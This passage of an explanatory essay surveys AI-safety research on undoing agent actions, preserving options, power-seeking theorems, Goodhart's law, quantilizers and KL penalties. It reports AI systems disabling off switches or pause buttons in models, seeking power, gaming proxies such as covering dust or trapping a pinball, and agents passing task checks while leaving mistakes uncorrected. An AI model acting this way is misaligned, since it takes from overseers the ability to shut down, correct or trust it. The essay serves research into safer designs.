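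One coauthor's approval of an AI's suggestions is weak evidence about which ratings are right, and Waghmare and Sufi don't present the result as a measure of accuracy. Many of the disagreements came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change or whether the agent would need someone else's help to reverse it. At least one came from an error. The AI proposed "no effect" for a tool that searches a web page because it missed that the tool could also write its results to a file.

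### When undoing erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tried undoing an agent's actions. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring a copy saved before the agent's edit removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work. This happened in all four versions of the file they tried.

The same thing happened with a database. The agent created a table, someone later added a row to it, and deleting the table deleted the row too. This was a perfect recovery by the usual test, because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

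The strangest case involved Git, a program that software developers use to record successive versions of their work. An agent recorded a change and a colleague then recorded another on top of it. The documented undo command removes the latest entry, so it took out the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. (The colleague's file itself survived on disk.)

Waghmare and Sufi built these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show that such losses can happen but not how often they do. The remedy they tested checks for later changes before undoing anything. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, a procedure that compared all three versions of the file removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file alone for someone to sort out.

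These results expose a weakness in any measure of reversibility based only on whether the earlier state can be restored. Other people keep working after the agent acts, and the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more of their work depends on it. An action that was easy to undo on Monday may be impossible to undo by Friday without disrupting that work, even if the saved copy is intact.

### Looking for a way back before acting

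Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes the instructions while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those the agent can exactly reverse, those it can only compensate for, and those it can do nothing about. They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". For example, if an agent has already paid for an indoor dinner, better planning won't let it switch to an outdoor barbecue for free. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it implies that some improvements have to come from better tools, such as a way to cancel, rather than a smarter agent.

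The paper also proposes a rule for how far back an agent should go when it gets new instructions. The agent looks through its past actions in order until it finds the first one that it can't exactly reverse and that conflicts with the new instructions. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for what came after, and plans the rest again. The agent goes back only as far as it must to resolve the conflict, which avoids wasting good work. In 1,008 test runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, divided among several methods, the rule discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again from scratch. The quality of the results was about the same (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, respectively). However, the tools were simulated, and the rule doesn't require the agent to check whether anyone else has built on the work it is about to undo.

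*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent's action can be undone before allowing it. A person first lists which tools can undo which others in a particular business, and how completely. Before each change, POLAR searches the list for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. An exact reversal scores close to 1, and an action with effects outside the system scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a reversal with steps that score 1, 0.99 and 0.81 scores 0.81. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80 or has no complete reversal.

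Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models at the airline. At the shop, five of the six models did worse, and the stronger models' scores usually fell.

The shop's results illustrate the trouble with banning irreversible actions. Returns and exchanges of delivered goods were among the actions POLAR blocked most often. They scored 0 because they have effects outside the system, but customers often want them. POLAR's rating depends only on whether the agent can undo an action, even when the customer has asked for it.

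It is also unclear how much the search for a reversal contributed to the gains. In a separate test at the airline, Kang and colleagues restricted one model to actions with an exact reversal. Their list for the airline contained none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when POLAR used the full list. Blocking nearly every change may therefore have helped as much as checking for a reversal. Kang and colleagues also did not carry out any of the reversals that POLAR found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

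### How well agents recover from mistakes

If no one can reliably predict which actions are reversible, another safeguard is to repair mistakes afterward, but few agents can do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, describes rollback as the rarest capability it covers. Even fewer agents can undo effects on the outside world, such as payments and deletions.

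Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, measured how agents behave after a mistake. They collected 129 mistakes that language-model agents had made in simulated tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored each task to the point just after the mistake and had other models take over. In some runs the model got no help. In others it was told that there had been a mistake, told which action was the mistake, or given guidance on the repair. A full recovery required the model to correct the mistake without damaging anything else, finish the task and, if there was a simulated customer, tell them about the mistake.

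The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with repair guidance. Across all the models, agents corrected about 2% of the mistakes without help. Telling them that there was a mistake, or even where it was, made almost no difference, but repair guidance raised the share they corrected to 11%. So failing to notice the mistake can't have been the whole problem.

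Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, many of them small, so the overall averages are weak evidence about the strongest agents. Dokme and colleagues also proved that 15 of the 129 mistakes were impossible to fix. They demonstrated a fix for 57 and couldn't settle the other 57. Given instructions for the repair, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 54% of runs on the mistakes it attempted that had a known fix. That is much better, but it still failed almost half the time.

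An agent can complete a task and still leave a mistake uncorrected. In one group of tests, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own check left the original mistake in place, including cases with a duplicate payment. In another group, agents that had received guidance corrected 84 mistakes but later undid 13 of the corrections.

### What "reversible" has to specify

Calling an action "reversible" has a definite meaning only once someone has specified which state must be restored, who can restore it, how soon, and who may have seen the change in the meantime.

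Whether an action can be undone depends on which state people want restored. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a robot that would knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool if it took its quickest route. If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If someone had balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, pool water can't replace it. The robot can't tell which case it is in by examining the bucket. Krakovna used this example in a 2021 interview with Filan while agreeing that a measure of impact probably can't be useful if it ignores what people value.

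Whether one of the mistakes in *SecondChance* was fixable depends on the same question. A user asked an agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist, and the agent placed an order to buy one share instead. The trading system could cancel the order but not delete the record of it. Dokme and colleagues required the order book to return to its original contents, so they classed the mistake as impossible to fix. A customer who cared only about the money might well have been satisfied with a cancellation.

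An agent may be unable to recover a file it has deleted, even though the company's technicians can restore it from a backup. Waghmare and Sufi call a change restorable only if the agent can reverse it with the permissions it already has. This definition makes sense for deciding what an agent may do unsupervised, but it creates an incentive to give agents more permissions, and the write access an agent needs to restore a file also lets it do damage. To protect against an agent that has itself gone wrong, the backup has to be somewhere the agent can't access.

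Whether an action counts as reversible can depend on time. In relative reachability, γ sets how much a delay matters, and at γ = 1 a repair that takes a century counts as much as one that takes a minute. In real software, the chance to repair can end abruptly. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, Chromium and Firefox could recover unsaved text from a simple form when someone reopened the closed tab, but not after the whole browser had restarted. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 of the mistakes they studied step by step to see when repair became impossible. Nine were irreparable as soon as the agent acted, 14 could still have been fixed by the agent at the end, and the researchers couldn't tell for the other seven. Quick detection wouldn't have helped in the nine cases, because only a check before the action could have prevented the damage.

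Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate release of information to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message, and don't let users of their system lower that rating. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email among the actions an agent can compensate for, because the agent can send a correction. Each classification suits some emails. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's medical records once the recipients have read them.

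A claim specific enough to act on would therefore be, for example, that the office manager can restore this spreadsheet to this morning's version from a saved copy any time this month, provided nobody else has edited the spreadsheet or received a copy.

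## Whose options stay open when an AI prepares for surprises?

Preparing for surprises usually means giving something up. A field that can take wheat, beans or potatoes will probably yield less wheat than one laid out for wheat alone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, explained why giving something up for flexibility can make sense even to someone who cares only about the average result.

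Suppose that clearing a forest today yields 12 and clearing it tomorrow yields 10. Tomorrow we will learn whether the standing forest is worth 20 or nothing, with equal chances. Its average worth is 10, so a planner who compares averages clears it today. But a planner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 20, and clear it for 10 if it turns out to be worth nothing:

value of waiting = ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15

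Waiting is therefore worth 15 instead of the 10 calculated from the averages, and the difference of 5 is the option value. It comes entirely from the bad case, in which the planner sells timber for 10 instead of keeping a worthless forest. Even if the delay cut the later yield to 5, waiting would be worth 12.5 and would still be the better choice. If no news were coming, waiting would be worth only 10, and the planner should clear the forest today.

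The calculation assumes that whoever decides tomorrow will act on what has been learned. Suppose an AI manages the forest and its objective counts only timber. It would clear the forest tomorrow whatever anyone had learned, so waiting would yield 10 and the option would be worth nothing. Waiting yields the extra 5 only if the people who learn what the forest is worth can still save it.

Scott's adaptable houses and farmland leave choices to the families and farmers who will use them later. The best-known AI designs for preserving options instead measure what the AI itself could still do.

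### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that designers will get an AI's objective wrong, notice the mistake and correct it. By then the AI may have broken equipment that it needs for the corrected objective. Nobody knows the right objective beforehand, but an action that interferes with one goal often interferes with many. Spilled paint, for example, is bad for every goal that requires a clean floor. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) therefore penalizes an AI for changing how well it could pursue a set of *auxiliary goals*, even if the right objective isn't among them:

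reward = task reward − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(nothing)]

Here Qᵢ(action) is the most the AI could expect to score on auxiliary goal *i* after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the most it could expect after doing nothing for one step. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses.

Suppose a robot that does nothing could score 10, 10 and 20 on three auxiliary goals. Breaking a vase would lower one of the 10s to 4, so the penalty would be λ × 6/40, or 0.15λ. Taking over a storeroom would raise one of the 10s to 16 and incur the same penalty.

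Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random value between 0 and 1.

| Test | What the AI should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP without a model | AUP with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Bump into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
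| Correction | Disable its off switch | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Offset | Put a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The researchers normally used 30 auxiliary goals, but five were enough. They took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is closely linked to the ability to achieve others. The small grids probably helped, since each random goal assigned a value to every possible position of the crate. For more realistic settings, Turner and colleagues suggested using a few auxiliary goals related to the task, such as handling vases or cleaning. They also expected that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains, so the table is only weak evidence that AUP's measure is better.

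The version that failed the Correction test was *model-free*, meaning it learned the value of each action from experience and had no model for looking ahead. In this test, someone switches the AI off unless it disables the switch within two steps. An AI that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the next, so the two choices look almost equally good. For example, if an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the AI stays on, and the future is discounted at γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 and waiting a step is worth 249, a difference of only 1 before scaling. The planning version compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for several steps, which is long enough for the shutdown to happen. The AI scores nothing after shutdown, so the difference is about 250.

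A larger λ doesn't solve the problem. Reaching the goal ends the game, so the AI can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and the scaled penalty is exactly λ. The reward for the task is 1, so an AI with λ above 1 never finishes it. The model-free version left its off switch alone only when λ was above 1.

### Later versions of the idea

In 2020 Turner and two other researchers tried AUP in SafeLife, a computer game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The AI had to create or remove some patterns without wrecking others. A single random auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many of the side effects, though the AI performed modestly worse.

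In the same year, Krakovna and colleagues proposed the *future-task method*, which replaces the penalty with a reward. The AI earns extra points for remaining able to complete tasks that people might give it later. This reward alone would give the AI a new reason to take the customer's sushi off the conveyor belt, in case a later task called for sushi. The AI therefore earns the points only for tasks that it could also have completed if it had done nothing so far, which excludes tasks that need the sushi.

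Recent tests are scarce. The closest is by Overman and Bayati, who kept the form of the AUP penalty but replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from other overseers. In one experiment, a language model played a text adventure while five smaller models rated each action for concerns such as honesty and fairness. The penalty depended on how far their ratings of an action differed from their ratings of the least harmful action available. The rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. A stricter setting reduced the rate to 6.2%, but the average reward fell from 54 to 39.5. These results are encouraging for the formula, but they aren't evidence that preserving options prevents harm, because the overseers rated the ethics of actions and did not measure options.

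### Why open options can mean power

An AI with many options is powerful, even though the term *low impact* suggests a modest one. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. If designers simply rewarded an AI for keeping its options open, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would leave it with none.

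Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, argue that many AIs would have such a reason even if nobody rewarded them for it. They define the power of a state as the AI's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (best total reward from this state on − reward for being in it now)

The fraction in front turns a discounted total into a reward per step. Suppose a goal gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1. An AI that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is ½, the average of a single random number. If the AI could choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power would be ⅔, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

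Their theorems imply, roughly, that if the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, the action with more futures is the better choice for most goals. Here "most" means that if you start with any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favor the action with more futures as will favor the other.

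*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end with a ghost killing the player, an apple or a cherry, and these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, and surviving is best in the other four.

Models usually represent being switched off as a state the AI can't leave, like being killed by a ghost in Pac-Man. An AI that maximizes its average reward over the long run will therefore avoid being switched off for most goals. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would reduce what the robot can do later, so for most goals the robot does better by leaving it whole at first. The same tendency to keep options open leads the robot both to spare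 the vase and to avoid being switched off.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The AI must act optimally in a world that has a finite number of states and that it can observe completely, and the larger set of futures must contain an exact copy of the smaller. The theorems also count every shuffled version of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good ones. It is a conjecture that such an AI would accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power takes power from others.

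Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the AI acts optimally. They require only that its way of making decisions be *retargetable*, meaning that every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be rearranged into one that leads to the larger set. If each such setting has *n* distinct rearrangements that do this, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. Suppose a number from 1 to 6 controls Pac-Man, and only 1 sends him into the ghost. Swapping the 1 with any other number saves him, so he survives at five of the six settings. A program that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

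The extension covers many more systems but makes the conclusion less alarming. A program that picks one of the three endings at random survives two times out of three, so it "tends to seek power" in this sense even though it has no goal. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the tendency will strengthen as training improves, because people want AIs they can direct toward many different tasks.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that none of this shows that AIs are likely to disempower humanity. An agent acts on the rewards it has, and we can infer little about what it will do from how it would behave if those rewards were shuffled. An agent can also find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

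His cleverest objection is to the theorems' reliance on the number of states. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that entering it is the better choice under most goals. If that is right, designers can easily make AIs harmless. But if a sophisticated AI would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

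Thorstad's first two objections are strong against predictions about AIs in general. They are weaker against an AI whose designers reward it for keeping its own options open, because the designers have given it a motive to do so. The Dreamland problem still applies, as it does to any design that counts options, because the count depends on how someone has divided the world into states.

### Penalizing gains as well as losses

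AUP addresses the worry about power by penalizing any change in the AI's options, rather than rewarding the AI for having them. Disabling the off switch therefore incurs a penalty. The AI has no special reason to switch itself off either, because that would also change its options.

The gridworlds support this reasoning. Turner and colleagues also tested a version of AUP that penalized only losses, and like relative reachability it disabled the off switch. Otherwise it did as well as the full version. However, this was one small grid, and the AI that passed had a perfect model of it. (An AI might evade the penalty altogether by building a helper to act for it.)

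A person can also lose options while the AI's own stay the same. Suppose a robot locks the pantry and keeps the key. It can still reach everything in the pantry, so the AUP penalty may be close to zero, but the family can't get to the food. Penalizing gains doesn't fix this, because the robot hasn't gained anything. Auxiliary goals about the family's access to food would help, but someone would have to think of them beforehand.

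### Measuring people's options directly

One response is to calculate what people can do and make that the AI's objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that has no task of its own and doesn't try to learn what people actually want. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one if they tried:

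a person's power = log₂ [sum over possible goals of (probability of achieving the goal)²]

Someone who can reliably achieve any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power, so someone with a sure choice between two outcomes has one bit. The measure favors reliability because it squares the probability of achieving each goal before adding them up. A person choosing between two coin tosses, with a different prize for each of the four possible results, has a 50% chance of getting any prize they aim for. The sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, which is zero bits.

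More options don't always give people more power under this formula, because the formula accounts for their mistakes. If the robot offers too many choices, people start choosing badly and are less likely to get what they want. Under one plausible assumption about how reliably people choose, the robot would offer about six options.

To combine different people's power, the robot tries to keep the following sum low:

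sum over people of 2^(−power)

This gives the most weight to people with the least power. Suppose two people have one bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes 1, and no gain for the other can make up for it. But the protection weakens as the group grows. Three people with one bit each give a sum of 1.5. If the robot takes away one person's last choice and raises the others to three bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, and the lower sum counts as an improvement.

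In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) make protection of the weakest adjustable by multiplying each person's power by a number ξ before calculating the sum. They find that ξ must be about 10 to protect one person's last choice against any gains to a thousand others who start with one bit each. How strongly to protect the weakest is a political choice that someone must make before the AI can calculate the sum.

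In the 2025 paper's only simulation, a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. It fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way in all five training runs. This is a good demonstration that an AI can help someone without knowing their goal, though it involved only one simulated person in a very small world.

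The shutdown problem arises here too. Heitzig and Potham considered a robot that could disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most versions of their model, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button. If a person can achieve eight goals with the robot's help and two without it, that person permanently loses two bits by destroying the robot. Being able to choose whether to destroy it adds at most one bit. When the robot's help makes a large enough difference, or people are likely enough to press pause, the robot may disable the pause button too.

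So a robot with no interest in its own options can still resist shutdown to preserve people's options. That would be right if its estimates were correct, but people are most likely to need the shutdown button when the estimates are wrong. The forest calculation has the same weakness. The option there is valuable only if people can overrule an AI that has misjudged the forest's worth, and a robot that misjudges its own usefulness would take away their ability to overrule it.

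Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other possible side effects. The robot might do research that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it is helping. It might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham also warn that mistakes in the robot's model of the world could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent researchers to try to break the design.

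### Helping one person at another's expense

It also matters whose options the AI counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a user in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. Some assistants maximized the user's influence over what happened next, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The researchers checked whether the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

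| What the assistant could do | Layouts where the bystander lost influence: assistant maximized the user's influence | Layouts where the bystander lost influence: assistant pursued the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighboring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighboring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 random layouts. The assistant that pursued the user's goal often froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements got in the way. The assistant that maximized the user's influence had less reason to freeze the bystander, since its calculations already accounted for the bystander moving at random. More capable assistants weren't always worse, but the choice of objective mattered most for the most capable ones.

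The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these cases look worse than they are. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. A random assistant might have moved it by chance, so this measure counts the failure to free the bystander as disempowerment. A comparison with doing nothing would have shown no harm.

Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximize the combined influence of the user and the bystander. Among 106 layouts where the original objective had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The researchers weighted both people equally, and they point out that no weighting is obviously correct.

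Scott's later users are even harder to include, because many of them don't exist yet. Heitzig and Potham count people's future power but discount it, by 1% per step in their simulation. If a step were a year, power at the end of an eighty-year spruce rotation would count for about 45% as much as power today. If a step were a day, power a year away would count for about 3%.

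## Does searching less hard protect against a wrong objective?

The penalties described so far are meant to make up for what an AI's objective leaves out. Mild optimization keeps the objective unchanged and weakens the search for the highest-scoring action. Whether that helps depends on how a strong search causes harm.

### Why strong search finds the errors

An action's score on a proxy objective is its true value plus an error. If a cleaning robot picks a route at random, the error is as likely to raise the route's score as to lower it. But the route that scores highest out of a thousand probably has a large positive error. If true values and errors are unrelated and follow the same bell curve, about half of the top route's lead over the average route comes from error.

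That is disappointing but harmless, since the winner is still better than average. Harm occurs when the highest scores belong to a different kind of action. Researchers call all these effects *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways that pursuing a score can fail to serve the goal behind it. In the *regressional* form, the top-scoring option's lead is only partly earned. In the *causal* form, an AI raises the score without improving what the score was tracking. For example, a robot scored on visible dust might cover the dust with a rug. In the *extremal* form, the score gets so high that its usual connection with the goal breaks down. A robot might lock the family out of the house because floors stay cleanest when nobody walks on them. In the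 *adversarial* form, something else exploits the score, such as a program that feeds the robot false readings. The four forms begin to appear in roughly that order as the search gets stronger.

Goodhart's law helps explain why, as Scott argued, a single metric does harm only when it dominates. Once a timber count determines what foresters plant and clear, they may sacrifice any uncounted use of the forest to produce more timber.

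Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example in which an AI can produce three outputs. An output's true value is the chance that it is acceptable. Its proxy score is weighted 60% on true value and 40% on an irrelevant feature that output C has a lot of.

| Output | Usual probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
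| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

If the AI chooses at random with the usual probabilities, the average true value is 0.743. If it maximizes the proxy, it always chooses C, however rare C is, and gets a true value of 0.4. Yet the proxy would look good in a test on ordinary outputs. Its correlation with true value is almost 0.9, because C is too rare to lower it much.

### Aiming for enough

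The oldest alternative to maximizing is *satisficing*, proposed by the economist Herbert Simon. Google DeepMind's research plan *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a satisficer as an agent that selects the first action whose score exceeds a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.6, both A and C are good enough. If the satisficer considers outputs in the order they usually come up, it will choose A 96% of the time, for an average true value of 0.88. With a threshold of 0.63, only C qualifies, so the satisficer does as badly as the maximizer. The order also matters, because the definition allows a satisficer to consider the most extreme plan first and settle for that.

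An *aspiration-based* agent aims for a particular expected score instead of a minimum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops the idea for several measures at once. If there is only one measure and the target is an expected proxy score of 0.60, the agent can reach it by choosing A six times out of seven and B otherwise, for an average true value of 0.86, or by choosing C three times out of four and B otherwise, for an average true value of only 0.45. Both policies hit the target, so the agent needs some other reason to prefer the first.

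### The quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer has such a reason built in, because it draws its actions from a distribution that people already trust. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in 2015. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the guarantee that makes the design attractive.

Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to *q*. (If an action falls on the border, it keeps part of that action's probability.) It then divides the probabilities it has kept by *q* so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

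Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(*a*), zero or more, which the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost = Σ Q(*a*) c(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ D(*a*) c(*a*)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are.

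MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, gives the example of an AI that must make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. If one in a million strategies used by human traders would cause a crash, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of those strategies would have at most a one in ten thousand chance of causing one, whereas a maximizer has no such limit.

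With Gans's figures and *q* at 0.5, the quantilizer keeps all of C's probability (0.02) and 0.48 of A's. Its average true value is (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.88. Smaller values of *q* give worse results:

| *q* | Chance of choosing C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 (same as the maximizer) | 100% | 0.40 |

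No other design has a better guarantee against costs of this kind. Suppose an opponent can put the hidden costs on any actions, as long as the average cost under the trusted distribution stays the same. They would put all the cost on the action whose probability the AI had multiplied the most. Among all the ways to keep that factor to at most 1/*q*, quantilizing earns the highest proxy score. If an AI takes an action that never occurs in the trusted distribution, the opponent can make that action as costly as they like.

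The guarantee holds only if everything the proxy leaves out is a cost. Suppose that half of the careful cleaners' routes go past the houseplants and water them, a benefit worth 100, and the other half wake the baby, a cost of 100. The cleaners' hidden effect averages zero. But if the routes that wake the baby are slightly faster, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 will wake the baby every time. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

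The guarantee also has to cover whole plans. If the robot quantilizes each step separately with *q* at 0.1, a ten-step sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was among human cleaners, so the guarantee provides no protection.

### How quantilizers performed

Carey tested the idea in three simple games, each with a misleading proxy. In one, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, so a trained maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In another, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In the third, video pinball, the maximizer trapped the ball, which could bounce forever between two bumpers.

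Carey trained the quantilizers on recordings of people playing, ranging from 380 games of pinball to 3,835 attempts with the robot. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. But the robot game was the only one in which a quantilizer (*q* = 0.01) clearly beat an AI that imitated all the recordings. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. The experiments are good evidence against maximizing a bad proxy, but they give little reason to prefer quantilizing to copying people.

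Copying people is valuable because their demonstrations can show what the designers leave out of the score, and Carey's analysis assumes that they show all of it. The routes of careful cleaners therefore contain some of their mētis, without anyone having to write it down. If a forestry quantilizer had drawn its plans from the habits of people who had lived off the old forest, few of those plans would have cleared all the underbrush.

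### What the guarantee leaves open

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. Recordings of people could supply one for cleaning a room, but nobody has recorded people curing Alzheimer's disease. If very few of the plans that people would produce contain a cure, *q* has to be tiny before the quantilizer is likely to find one, and the guarantee becomes almost worthless. Human behavior may also be less safe than it looks, because a mistake that costs little when one trader makes it could cost far more when a million copies of an AI make it at once.

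Choosing *q* is no easier. If designers can accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a crash, and human strategies carry a one-in-a-million chance, then *q* must be at least 0.01. But this calculation requires an estimate of costs that the objective leaves out. In Gans's example, a quantilizer does worse than random choice once *q* falls below about 0.064, yet its proxy score keeps rising, so designers who looked only at the score would not notice. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) left open whether a quantilizing agent could adjust its threshold as it learned.

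Another worry is that a limited optimizer could create an unlimited one. A satisficer that needs a high score may find that the easiest way to get it is to build a maximizer, and nothing in its rule counts against doing so. A quantilizer is safer if nobody in the trusted distribution would build such a thing, but people do build optimizers. Suppose that one in a thousand of a software team's plans involves running a program that maximizes the same score. Those plans would probably score well, so a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 might choose one 10% of the time. (Quantilizers are also among the decision rules that Turner and Tadepalli consider in their work on power-seeking.)

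The objection most likely to matter to companies is the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that limited optimization is unlikely to be worth this loss, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, even where the objective is good.

### Staying close to a reference model

AI companies do use a related method when they train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to earn high scores from it. Since the reward model makes mistakes, developers commonly subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training:

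reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference model

*KL divergence* is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's responses. The model hardly changes if λ is large, and becomes a maximizer if λ is close to zero.

With Gans's three outputs, the average true value is 0.82 when λ is 0.1 and 0.86 when λ is 0.04. As λ shrinks further, the average falls to 0.78 at 0.01 and 0.55 at 0.005, and it approaches 0.40 as λ approaches zero. The penalty therefore works about as well as a quantilizer if designers choose λ well, and choosing λ poses the same problem as choosing *q*.

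Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail more fundamentally. It depends on whether the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that extreme errors become rarer only slowly as their size increases. (More exactly, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.)

Suppose that one in a million of the reference model's responses has a mistaken score of 10,000. If optimization raises the probability of that response to one in a thousand, the average score goes up by about 10, and the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.006. Now suppose that one response in a billion has a mistaken score of a million. Raising its probability to one in 100,000 also adds about 10 to the average, but the divergence is only about 0.00008. With sufficiently rare and extreme errors, a model can reach any average score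 with an arbitrarily small divergence. Nearly all of its responses are the same as before, so it is no more useful than the reference model.

This trick doesn't work when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error larger than *t* falls as e⁻ᵗ, raising the average error by 10 this way requires a divergence of about 10, whether the model uses errors of 100 or 1,000. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, relaxing the penalty makes true value rise without limit, provided true value has no upper bound.

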